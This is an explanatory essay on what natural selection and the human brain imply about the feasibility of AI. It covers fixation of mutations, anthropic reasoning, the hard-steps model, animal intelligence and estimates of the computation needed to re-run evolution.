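# Evolution as an unplanned optimiser, and what the human brain shows about the reach of AI

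## How evolution optimises, and the argument built on it

The evolutionary argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that natural selection produced the human brain without a plan, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to build machines that think at least as well as people do. Writers on AI have made this argument since at least the 1970s, usually to support the view that such machines are coming. Sceptics cite the brain as a sign of how far AI has to go, because people learn to talk, drive and invent in ways that the machines of the day do not match. Both camps treat the brain as an existence proof, an example that shows something is possible without showing how to make it or what resources that would take. Whether the brain can show more than possibility depends first on what sort of process natural selection is.

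Natural selection happens when individuals vary, offspring inherit their parents' traits, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Offspring inherit traits through genes, which cells copy with occasional errors called mutations. Variants that help reproduction become more common, new mutations arise on top of them, and useful changes accumulate. Natural selection is therefore an optimiser, meaning a process that searches among possible designs and keeps those that score higher on some measure, whether or not anyone intends it. The measure here is reproduction, and biologists call an organism's score its fitness.

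### A variant with a 1% advantage

Take a population of one million simple organisms, each with a single copy of every gene. The population neither grows nor shrinks, so an ordinary individual leaves one surviving offspring on average. Then a copying error gives one individual a variant that raises its average to 1.01. The extra 0.01 is the variant's selective advantage, which geneticists write as *s*.

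The variant is an improvement, and it will almost certainly disappear. The statistician R.A. Fisher worked out why in 1922, and Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, retraces the reasoning. An average of 1.01 hides a lot of luck: some carriers leave three offspring and some leave none. If the numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of this kind, the first carrier has a 36% chance of leaving no offspring at all. To get the chance of eventual loss, call it *x*, note that a carrier's line dies out only if the line of every one of its offspring dies out too. For Poisson numbers this gives the equation

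*x* = exp(1.01 × (*x* − 1)),

whose solution below 1 is about 0.98. The geneticist J.B.S. Haldane found the shortcut: for small *s*, the chance of survival is roughly 2*s*, here 2%. The same useful mutation would have to arise about fifty times, on average, to take hold once. Even a 10% advantage, as Charlesworth remarks, goes to waste about 80% of the time.

Once a lucky variant has a few hundred carriers, luck averages out and the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by about 1% a generation. Stephan (2025), in *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint*, gives the time for such a variant to spread from a single copy to nearly the whole population of size *N* as 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. With a million organisms and a 1% advantage, that is about 2,760 generations. For the first 690, fewer than one organism in a thousand carries the variant. (For organisms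 with two copies of each gene, *Sweeps in time* gives a slightly different formula, which yields about 2,000 generations for the same figures.) In a species with 25 years between generations, the 2,760 generations needed to spread this one small improvement would take 69,000 years.

So the search is slow and throws away most of what it finds. Chance also partly determines which solution turns up. Charlesworth notes that populations under the same pressure may adapt through different mutations, as human populations have done with resistance to malaria.

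### What "without foresight" means

A mutation spreads, or fails to, because of its effects on the organisms that carry it now. Benefits it might bring many generations later make no difference. A lineage can therefore get stuck at a local optimum, a design that is better than any design a small change away, even though a much better one exists further off. A familiar example is the vertebrate eye, where the optic nerve leaves through the retina and makes a blind spot. The roboticist Moravec (1976) pointed out in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that in octopuses and squid the nerve attaches at the back, so they have no blind spot. The usual explanation for the vertebrate layout is that evolving the better one would require intermediate stages with worse eyes.

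The rule that each evolutionary step must bring an immediate benefit is a good rule of thumb but slightly too strict. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied evolution in small programs that copied themselves with random errors and competed for processing time. Programs got extra time for performing any of nine logic functions, with more time for harder functions. The hardest function compared two 32-bit strings and marked every position where they matched. The ancestral program could perform none of the nine, but 23 of 50 populations evolved the hardest.

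In the population that the team followed most closely, the hardest function appeared at the 111th step of the successful lineage. Of those steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The 110th step destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. The next mutation produced the hardest function, and when the team reversed the harmful step in that program, the function vanished. Three of the 23 populations had depended on a harmful step of this kind. A lineage can cross a dip in fitness if the dip is narrow and the next mutation comes quickly; in this case, only two programs ever carried the harmful version. Wide dips are harder to cross. Lenski and colleagues conclude that the complex functions evolved by building on simpler ones, provided that the simpler ones were also rewarded. The researchers had set up that series of rewards themselves, and a natural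 environment need not contain one.

Selection does not favour intelligence for its own sake either. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) bred some lines of guppies for larger brains and others for smaller ones. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that after only two generations the lines differed by 9% in relative brain size, and that their cognitive abilities differed as well. This is far quicker than the example above, because a breeder can select strongly among differences that already exist. But the larger-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer young, as Bushwick reported in *Bigger Brains Come at a Cost*. Without a breeder, a variant with those effects spreads only if greater intelligence makes up for the lost offspring.

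In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-author Carl Shulman give a longer list of such handicaps (Shulman and Bostrom 2012). They observe that a better brain uses more energy and often takes longer to mature, and where animals die young, learning has little time to make up for these disadvantages. Much selection acts on traits unrelated to thinking, such as immune defences against parasites that keep evolving. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep occurring. Engineers who ran an artificial evolution to produce intelligence could remove most of this waste, which is one reason to think they might do better than nature did.

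### How engineers train a network

Current AI is trained with a different optimiser, gradient descent. A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which people often compare loosely to the synapses of a brain. A language model is a neural network that reads text in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. In its main phase of training, it is scored on how well it predicts the next token. Gradient descent improves this score by calculating, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and by how much. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats.

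A one-parameter "network" that multiplies its input by *w* illustrates gradient descent. If *w* is 2 and the input is 3, the output is 6. If the right answer is 9, the squared error is 9. The slope of the error with respect to *w*, found by calculus, is −18, so raising *w* lowers the error. With a step size of 0.01, the procedure adds 0.18 to *w*, which moves the output to 6.54 and reduces the squared error to about 6.05. A mutation would have moved *w* up or down at random, and only the number of offspring, generations later, would have shown whether the change helped. Gradient descent's advantage is enormous in a network with billions of parameters, because one pass of the calculation gives the slope for all of them.

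Gradient descent has no more foresight than natural selection. It too makes small changes, can get stuck where no small change helps, and improves only what the measure rewards. No one with foresight intervened in the evolution of the vertebrate eye, but engineers can see that training has stalled and change the data, the network or the measure, or start again.

A person's abilities come from two processes that run at very different speeds. The outer loop is the slow process that shapes a learner. For people it is evolution, which alters genes over generations. The inner loop is the learning that the learner does within one life. For example, a person inherits the capacity to learn French but has to learn the language itself. A learner's prior is what it assumes or has built in before it meets a task's data, and a newborn's prior comes from the outer loop. Sample efficiency means how little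 data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. When a person learns something quickly, it is partly because of their prior.

The division between outer and inner loops is less obvious in machines. In the simplest reading, the engineers' choice of network and learning rule is the outer loop and training is the inner loop. But a trained language model can also adapt to examples in its input without changing its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. If this corresponds to learning within a lifetime, then training corresponds to evolution. Neither reading fits exactly, but the choice matters because it determines whether a model's training text is compared to what a person learns in a lifetime or to the evolutionary history that shaped the human brain.

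### From birds to machines

Moravec based his version of the evolutionary argument on a general principle, writing that designing something as good as what evolved naturally "is not an impossibly difficult task". His precedent was heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. He added the converse, that we should not expect to find in nature any device too difficult for our technology to build. Taken literally, the converse is false, since no laboratory in 1976 could have built a housefly.

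He also used an analogy with engines to predict when machines would match human thought. He argued that almost anything will fly with enough power for its weight, that flight is very hard without it, and that computing power plays the same part in thought. He estimated that the computers of the day were about a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at the things it does best. He thought engineers could close the gap in ten years and human equivalence might follow in the next decade, but it did not arrive in the 1980s.

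The unsigned *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is an early reply to a closely related paper, probably by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, whose initials are on the file. The commenter doubted that the ideas then current would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and suspected that existing computers might be enough if someone programmed them well. He also objected to the inference from animals to design, because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". Animals have nerve nets because evolution could reach them, which does not show that nets are the best or only route for an engineer. The objection does not affect the existence proof, but it undermines much of what Moravec had hoped to learn from it about method.

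The dispute over timing is still unsettled. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* illustrates it with an imaginary argument from before the aeroplane. One side expects flight at about the time when engines match bird muscle for power per unit of weight. The other replies that birds took billions of generations of billions of individuals to evolve, so builders may progress just as slowly by trial and error. On the essay's data, the first side was right. This gives some support to Moravec's way of thinking, but it is only one technology, and everyone who cites it already knows the outcome.

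In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) states the argument in its simplest form. Evolution produced human-level intelligence; if evolution could, then we can, before long; so unless something prevents us, there will be AI, meaning artificial intelligence of at least human level. The second step relies on the idea that evolution produced intelligence without any prior intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should do it much faster. By "before long", Chalmers means within centuries. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

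Chalmers lists four objections an opponent could raise: that evolution had supernatural help, that it relied on processes no machine can copy, that its history was too complicated to duplicate, or that it needed an enormous amount of luck. To block these, he adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, where "nonmiraculously" is meant to exclude extraordinary luck. This makes the middle step safer, but anyone who suspects that human intelligence was a freak accident will now reject the first premise, which had looked like uncontroversial biology.

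Shulman and Bostrom give that suspicion a premise of its own. In slightly shortened form, their argument runs:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it was non-hard for evolution, then either (a) it is not extremely difficult for engineers, by whatever method they choose, or (b) they will before long have computers fast enough to repeat the relevant evolution artificially.
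4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The conclusion is that human-level machine intelligence will exist before too long. Route (b) does not need premise 4, since the artificial evolution would produce the result by itself.

Premise 1 is secure, and Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant premise 4. In premise 2, "non-hard" means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and that most planets with life get there. In the hard case, only one living planet in 10^1000 does. We cannot simply infer from our own existence which case we are in, because of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can find themselves only in places where observers exist. Route (b) depends on how much computing evolution's search would take.

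Route (a) requires confidence in engineers. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, evidence for that confidence has to come from outside the evolutionary argument, and anyone with enough of it would not need the argument, having already concluded that researchers can solve even extremely difficult problems. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, make the best case for a middle position by treating evolution as an upper bound on difficulty. If thoughtful search beats random search by a wide margin, a problem that evolution solved should be well within reach. His examples are fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which came easily to people and hardly at all to evolution. These show that foresight can win by a wide margin, but the margin varies from problem to problem, as the housefly shows and Shulman himself allows, and nobody knows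 in advance what it is for intelligence.

### Five conclusions the brain might support

People who argue from the brain to machines may be arguing for any of five things.

1. The ability is possible. Some arrangement of matter can do it. If brains are physical systems, a brain that does it settles the point.
2. The ability is feasible for engineers: people can find a design that has it, and build it. Here the brain needs help from premises 2 and 3 above.
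3. The ability is cheap, in data, energy, computing or money. A brain shows what one learner consumes when the design already exists. The price of finding a design is a separate matter, and so is the price of running one on other hardware.
4. The ability is near. Nothing about a brain carries a date. Moravec took his from computer hardware, and Chalmers left himself centuries.
5. The ability has an upper limit at about the level that people reach. An existence proof cannot show this, because it sets a floor. Aircraft passed birds within a few decades, as Moravec noted. Chalmers mentions the possibility that humans sit at a local maximum, with no easy path to anything more intelligent, and finds it not very plausible. To defend it, one would need an argument from physical constraints that bind machines as well as brains.

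An ability that is near must be feasible, and one that is feasible must be possible, but an ability can be possible without being feasible, or feasible without being near. It can also be feasible without being cheap, since engineers might know exactly how to build something that nobody could afford to run.

Sceptical arguments usually add a premise that no current AI does what the brain does. Unlike the premise about the brain, this one can go out of date as machines improve. In the 1970s Moravec accurately reported that chess programs played at a good amateur level, that other programs understood spoken commands from a vocabulary of a hundred words, and that results had been most disappointing in seeing, hearing and common sense. Chess programs now beat every human player, and an ordinary phone takes dictation. People's ability to follow speech still shows that following speech is possible,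 as it did in 1976. The claim that "no current AI does this" needs a date and the name of the system that failed, and even then it describes only how far engineers had got by that date.

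## Whether intelligence was hard to evolve: the evidence of crows and octopuses

The evolutionary argument works only if human-level intelligence was not hard for natural selection to produce. Our own existence cannot establish this, because of the observation selection effect. Even if intelligence arises on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the observers there will find that it evolved.

Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. The sonar of bats and dolphins suggests that sonar is not absurdly hard to evolve, because observers could have arisen on a planet without it. But observers can arise only where intelligence has evolved, so our own existence may not show that intelligence was easy to evolve. The same doubt applies to everything that intelligence required. Shulman and Bostrom list nervous systems, complex cells, the origin of life and even the layout of the Solar System as things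 that might have been flukes without our being able to tell.

### Ten rooms or a thousand

Philosophers disagree about what people may infer from their own existence, and Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to explain the two leading views. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a numbered room. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You wake in one of the rooms knowing all this, and then learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

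Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself as belonging to, such as humans or intelligent beings. When you wake, heads and tails are equally likely, because everyone wakes in a room either way. You then learn that your number is low. This was certain under heads but had only a 1% chance under tails, so the odds are now 100 to 1 for heads, a probability of 100/101.

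Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. You multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of people who would be in your situation if it were true, so when you wake, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. The low room number then favours heads by the same factor, which leaves you at even odds.

The same reasoning applies with planets in place of rooms. If your reference class is evolved intelligent beings, SSA leaves the probabilities unchanged, since all such beings live on planets where intelligence evolved, whether that is common or rare. SIA multiplies the odds in favour of "easy" by about 10^1000, because there are about that many times as many observers like us if intelligence is easy to evolve. Suppose someone started at even odds, and biologists then found evidence that favoured "hard" by a trillion trillion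 to one. Under SIA, that person's odds in favour of "easy" would fall from 10^1000 to 1 to 10^976 to 1.

Humans appeared late in Earth's history and nobody has seen any aliens, which slightly weakens SIA's support for easy intelligence. If intelligence evolved very easily, civilisations would have appeared early, and we might see many of them. Taking this into account, Shulman and Bostrom find that SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not with it being nearly as rare as in the hard case.

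Many people find this suspicious, because SIA settles a question about biology with almost no evidence from animals. Another objection is that if we give any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us, SIA makes it certain. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, add that SIA would make it hard to refute a theory on which every planet has a vast number of copies on "other planes". SIA still has defenders. Several philosophers arrived at it as a reply to the doomsday argument, which applies reasoning like SSA to our place in human history and concludes that humanity will probably end fairly soon.

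Anyone who accepts SIA can take the premise as established. Under SSA, the premise needs evidence that was not guaranteed by our existence. The two main sources are animals outside our own line of descent and the dates in the fossil record.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Convergent evolution is when separate lineages evolve the same ability independently. Our existence guarantees that one lineage evolved whatever abilities intelligence needs, but not that a second did.

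Octopuses are the most distant case, having last shared an ancestor with humans at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe that ancestor, which also gave rise to earthworms, as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, as well as memory, visual communication and tool use. Corvids, the family that includes crows and ravens, last shared an ancestor with humans about 300 million years ago. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves to hunt insects, and use deception to protect their food stores from thieves. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Elephants, which last shared an ancestor with humans about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and pass the mirror test, which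 checks whether an animal recognises its own reflection.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this evidence should change someone's view. Suppose you start with a 50% credence that intelligence was hard to evolve, with 10% on each of five possible barriers: the first neurons, memory, flexible learning, tool use, and the last stretch to human level. Crows and octopuses rule out memory, learning and tool use as barriers. That leaves 20% for "hard" and 50% for "easy", so your credence in "hard" drops to about 29% once the two are rescaled to total 100%. The remaining credence in "hard" is split between the first neurons and the last stretch, for which there is no second lineage to compare.

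The calculation assumes that the animals are independent cases. Birds are a good test of this, because anatomists have compared their brains with those of mammals in detail. Mammals have a neocortex, a six-layered sheet that handles much of perception and thought. Birds have no such sheet, yet they can make tools, handle abstract numbers, reason about causes and anticipate the future. According to *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers*, people once thought birds incapable of the finer mammalian skills because they lacked a neocortex. The birds' abilities seem to arise in the pallium, which covers the deeper parts of the brain and has cells arranged mostly in clusters instead of layers.

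In the 1960s Harvey Karten described circuits in the bird pallium that process information much as those of the neocortex do. *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits* explains that this likeness led him to propose that birds and mammals inherited the circuit from a common ancestor. If he was right, the circuit evolved once, more than 300 million years ago, and crows show only what selection can build on it. If the circuits arose separately, selection produced a similar circuit twice, which is much better evidence that such circuits are easy to evolve.

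There is some evidence for separate origins. *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins* reports that the two regions come from different parts of the pallium, although scientists have long thought their functions similar. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* reports that in birds, the neurons that receive sensory input also connect directly to the striatum, which helps prepare movements, and that another type of neuron sends more feedback than its mammalian counterpart. It also reports that both kinds of brain arrange sensory input as a map of the body and have something like columns. None of this rules out a simpler shared circuit that the two lineages later modified. Octopuses do not raise this difficulty, because the ancestor they share with us had so little nervous system to pass on.

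Even octopuses inherited neurons, though, and Shulman and Bostrom count nervous systems among the features that evolved only once. Eyes show how an old inheritance can make later evolution look easier than it was. They evolved in many lineages, with widely different anatomy, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Some equally obscure feature of the wormlike ancestor of octopuses and humans may have made intelligence possible in both, and evolving that feature may have taken extraordinary luck. Engineers may not need the same luck, because they only have to reproduce whatever neurons contribute to thought, not evolve a neuron. Computer models of single neurons predict their behaviour well, but the models could be missing something subtle that matters.

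### The hard-steps model

The second kind of evidence began with a coincidence that the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out in 1983. Intelligence took more than four billion years to appear on Earth, and the Sun's lifetime is of the same order, though the two timescales have no obvious reason to be similar. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than stars age, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it typically takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do must produce it before their star fails, usually late in the time available. Carter thought the second explanation more likely.

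In his model, intelligence requires *n* hard steps in a fixed order. A step is hard if its average waiting time, once the earlier steps are in place, is longer than *T*, the time the planet stays habitable. Almost no planet completes the sequence. The question is when the steps happen on the planets that do.

Let step *i* have a small chance λ*ᵢ* per billion years. The probability that all *n* steps happen in order within *T* is approximately

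λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ*ₙ* × *Tⁿ*/*n*!

The probability density for any particular set of dates, in the right order, is about λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ*ₙ*. Dividing this by the first expression gives the density for those dates on a planet that succeeded, and the λs cancel. The result, *n*!/*Tⁿ*, is the density for *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T* and read from left to right. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces, each with an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1). If one step became a million times less likely, there would be a million times fewer successful planets, but the expected dates on them would not change.

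For four steps in a window of 5.5 billion years, the average spacing is 5.5/5 = 1.1 billion years. The steps should come at about 1.1, 2.2, 3.3 and 4.4 billion years, with 1.1 billion left at the end. Earth is close to this pattern, since it is about 4.5 billion years old and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable for complex life in roughly another billion. The dates on any one planet could differ a good deal from these averages.

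The economist Robin Hanson explains the result with an example about locks, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you hear about the attempt only if all five open in time. The locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick. In Hanson's example of a successful run, the three hardest locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, and you couldn't tell from those times which lock was which. If one of them were replaced with a lock that takes a million years on average, it would still open in a fraction of an hour in any successful run.

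The dates are better evidence of the number of steps. If humans arrived 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period, all *n* points fell in the first 80% of the line, which has a chance of 0.8*ⁿ*.

| Number of hard steps | Chance of finishing as early as humans did |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 12 | 7% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | about 1 in 5 billion |

So the evidence fits a handful of hard steps but not hundreds. Carter proposed only one or two, because he expected the Earth to stay habitable for several billion more years. The model treats each step as permanent, although mass extinctions can undo steps. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this could make the model undercount hard steps, but they think the effect is modest at plausible rates of catastrophe.

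The same reasoning limits how many hard steps could be recent. Suppose there were four and the last was the appearance of humans. The other three would fall at random over the preceding 4.4 billion years, and the chance that any of them fell in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 0.4%. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that this period contains at most one hard step. The chance that any of the other three fell in the 560 million years since our last common ancestor with octopuses is about a third.

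### Did Earth have any hard steps?

Carter assumed that hard steps exist and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead fixed the list of steps and estimated how long each was likely to take. Their fullest version has four steps: the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms such as plants and animals, whose cells have a nucleus), sexual reproduction, and intelligence. For each step, they spread their starting probabilities evenly over orders of magnitude of the average wait, from the time a fast bacterium takes to divide up to 10^19 years. They then updated these probabilities using fossil dates, correcting for the fact that we could only have observed a planet where every step happened in time.

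Before the update, there was an 18% probability that a planet like Earth had a better than 1% chance of producing intelligence. After the update, using one reasonable set of dates, that probability fell to 0.03%. There was then about an 89% probability that the chance was less than one in 10^24, which is roughly one success among all the stars in the observable universe.

The last figure is much less reliable than it looks. The fossil dates are strong evidence against fast steps, but they fit a long average wait and an extremely long one equally well. The probability given to extremely long waits therefore depends on the range chosen at the start, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge. They calculate that if the longest average wait allowed for a step were 10 billion years, half the probability would go to rates with a better than 1% chance of success. They consider this limit far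 too strict, because some steps may have needed a precise combination of rare chemical or genetic events. That argument rests on biochemistry, and the fossil dates provide no evidence for it.

Carter had also assumed that nothing else delayed our arrival, writing that it was "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) reply in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that Earth scientists can easily think of one. Humans may have come late because the planet took so long to become fit for them. Judging by the highest-altitude permanent settlements, people need air with at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen. The atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, so humans could have lived on Earth for only the last 9% of its history. An open fire needs even more oxygen, about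 88% of today's level.

Hard steps should also be unique, because something so improbable is unlikely to happen twice. Mills and colleagues argue that a step might look unique for other reasons. The first lineage to take it may have occupied the niche and shut out later attempts, or other lineages may have taken it and died out without a trace. Plants and algae can photosynthesise because an ancestor took bacteria into its cells over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Mills and colleagues cite an amoeba called *Paulinella*, which acquired its own photosynthetic bacteria separately about 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

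Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They concede that the usual candidates for hard steps (the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and humans) are spaced fairly evenly, as the model predicts. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also tried an oxygen delay in their own calculation, making the last two transitions impossible until conditions were right. This shifted probability towards faster rates, but over 60% of the probability stayed on rates that give less than one chance in 10^12. If oxygen explains our late arrival, the lateness is no longer good evidence that the steps were hard, but they could still have been. An unlikely step could have happened promptly by luck once there was enough oxygen, and we could only find ourselves on a planet where it did.

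Watson (2025) combines the two explanations in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*. He notes that the photosynthesis that produced Earth's oxygen may itself have been a hard step, and that oxygen then took hundreds of millions of years to build up. He therefore adds a total delay Δ to the model, during which no further hard step can occur. For *n* hard steps in a window of length *T*, the expected date of the last step becomes (*nT* + Δ)/(*n* + 1). If the window is 5.7 billion years and humans appeared 80% of the way through it, the model without delays fits best with four steps. A delay of 1.5 billion years lowers the best fit to between two and three, including the appearance of humans. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson similarly favours roughly three to nine hard steps, or fewer if delays account for part of the time.

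Astronomers may be able to test whether the evolution of intelligent life involved hard steps. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was one, they should almost never find a planet whose atmosphere contains both plentiful oxygen and a gas such as methane, a combination that suggests living things are replenishing both. If there were no hard steps, such planets should be common among those that have life and stay habitable long enough.

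Much of this dispute can stay unresolved for AI, because what matters to engineers is how much luck the evolution of brains required. Shulman observes that engineers do not need to design multicellular life, since they already have computers. The same is true of photosynthesis and the cell nucleus. A planet may need enormous luck to evolve life as complex as worms, but that would not make intelligence any harder to build.

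### From crows to people

The abilities of crows and octopuses fall well short of human intelligence, and their ways of thinking may not extend much further, just as chess programs beat every human player with methods that do not work for most other tasks. If so, the ease with which these abilities evolved is little evidence of how hard human intelligence was to evolve. The first nervous systems may even have come in several kinds, most of which could not develop much further but occupied the niche and kept anything better from evolving. Shulman and Bostrom note that the timing model could not detect this if some nervous system always evolved quickly. Planets with a poor design would have no observers, and on the rest the dates of evolutionary steps would look ordinary.

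Only one living species also has human-level ability, which may mean that it evolved only once. On its own, this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions and become the dominant tool-user, so most civilisations might have no rival species even if intelligence is fairly easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-level ability may have evolved several times among our close relatives and that our ancestors may have eliminated the others, though researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. Mills and colleagues also argue that nearly every ability behind human technology, including tool use, abstraction and the passing on of learned behaviour, exists in some form in other animals.

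Watson draws the opposite conclusion. He sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years, so he considers the human combination of traits an unlikely step. Pre-emption by humans does not explain why no such species appeared earlier. Low oxygen explains only part of the delay, because on the dates that Mills and colleagues give, the air has had enough oxygen for some 400 million years. A wait of that length is consistent both with a step that typically takes a few hundred million years and with one that would normally take trillions.

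Shulman draws three possible conclusions from the animals. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a wormlike start. There may be a hard step between animals like crows or chimpanzees and people. Or the common ancestor may, by luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. Under SSA, we cannot tell which is right without further evidence about how brains work, and Shulman and Bostrom claim only moderate support for the premise. Together, the animals and the dates are strong evidence against a long series of lucky breaks in the evolution of brains, and against the idea that memory, learning or tool use was the great fluke. But they are compatible with one lucky break in the ancestral nervous system and another between animal and human intelligence, and they don't limit how improbable either was. If either was very improbable, repeating evolution artificially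 could require simulating a great many planets instead of one.

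## What it would cost to repeat evolution on computers

If evolving intelligence took no more luck than one planet could supply, engineers could in principle create human-level intelligence without understanding it, by simulating brains that vary and reproduce until clever ones appear. Whether they could do it in practice depends on computing power, which is measured in two units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, used to count total computation. FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second, a measure of speed.

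Shulman and Bostrom start by leaving most of life out of their estimate. About 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells are alive today, and evolving the molecules that supply cells with energy may have taken up much of natural selection's optimising power. Engineers can skip this step because their computers run on electricity. That leaves the evolution of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of animals because most of the computation in artificial evolution goes into testing the candidates, and testing a brain means letting it develop, learn and act.

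### The estimate, line by line

The world has about 10^19 insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. This estimate is deliberately high, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom multiply by ten to cover birds, reptiles, mammals and the tiny crustaceans called copepods, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at once. Before farming, there were fewer than ten million people, and their neurons made up less than a ten-millionth of the total.

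The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes:

| Type of model | FLOPS per neuron |
|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as one system | 1 to 10 |
| Very simple model of a single neuron | 1,000 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million |
| Model that divides each neuron into many compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 |

Finally, Shulman and Bostrom squeeze a billion years of evolution into one year of computing, so the simulation has to run 10^9 times faster than life. The required speed is the product of the three numbers:

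- low end: 10^25 neurons × 1 FLOPS × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOPS
- high end: 10^25 neurons × 10^10 FLOPS × 10^9 = 10^44 FLOPS

The paper gives a range of 10^31 to 10^44. The high end matches its inputs, but the low end is a thousand times smaller than those inputs imply. To reach it, simulating a neuron would have to take only a thousandth of an operation per second, and every model the paper mentions needs more than that. Subtracting the last three orders of magnitude twice would produce the printed figure, but the paper doesn't show the working that would confirm this.

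The slip affects Shulman and Bostrom's claim that a century of hardware progress at the pace of the time would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were improving tenfold every 6.7 years. A century at that pace adds about 15 orders of magnitude, which would bring a supercomputer to roughly 10^31 FLOPS. That would very nearly close the gap at the low end of the printed range, but if the low end is corrected to 10^34, their claim holds across the whole range.

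A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the total is between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Unlike the required speed, this total does not depend on the choice of one year, since a computer a hundred times slower could do the same work in a century.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

A later estimate has had more influence on AI forecasts. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, one with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She compared six answers based on biology, which she called anchors. Her evolution anchor is all the computation that animal brains have done since the first neurons.

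Cotra dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago and rounds this to 10^16 seconds. She bases the number of animals on nematodes, a phylum of small worms, and assumes 10^21 of them are alive at any time. One well-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses, so she assigns each worm 10^4 FLOPS. Together the worms perform 10^25 FLOPS, which over 10^16 seconds comes to 10^41 FLOP.

She leaves out larger animals because, she argues, they add only about as much as the worms. Today's seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOPS each, total 7 × 10^24 FLOPS, and for most of evolutionary history there were no people. Her figure for one human brain is in the middle of the 10^13 to 10^17 range in a report by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

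Cotra's total is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but this is partly a coincidence. The worm has 302 neurons, so her estimate works out to about 30 FLOPS per neuron, compared with 1 in their low-end estimate. Combining her figure per neuron with their neuron count would give about 10^43 FLOP. Cotra writes that she has not investigated the inputs very thoroughly and that more research could easily improve them.

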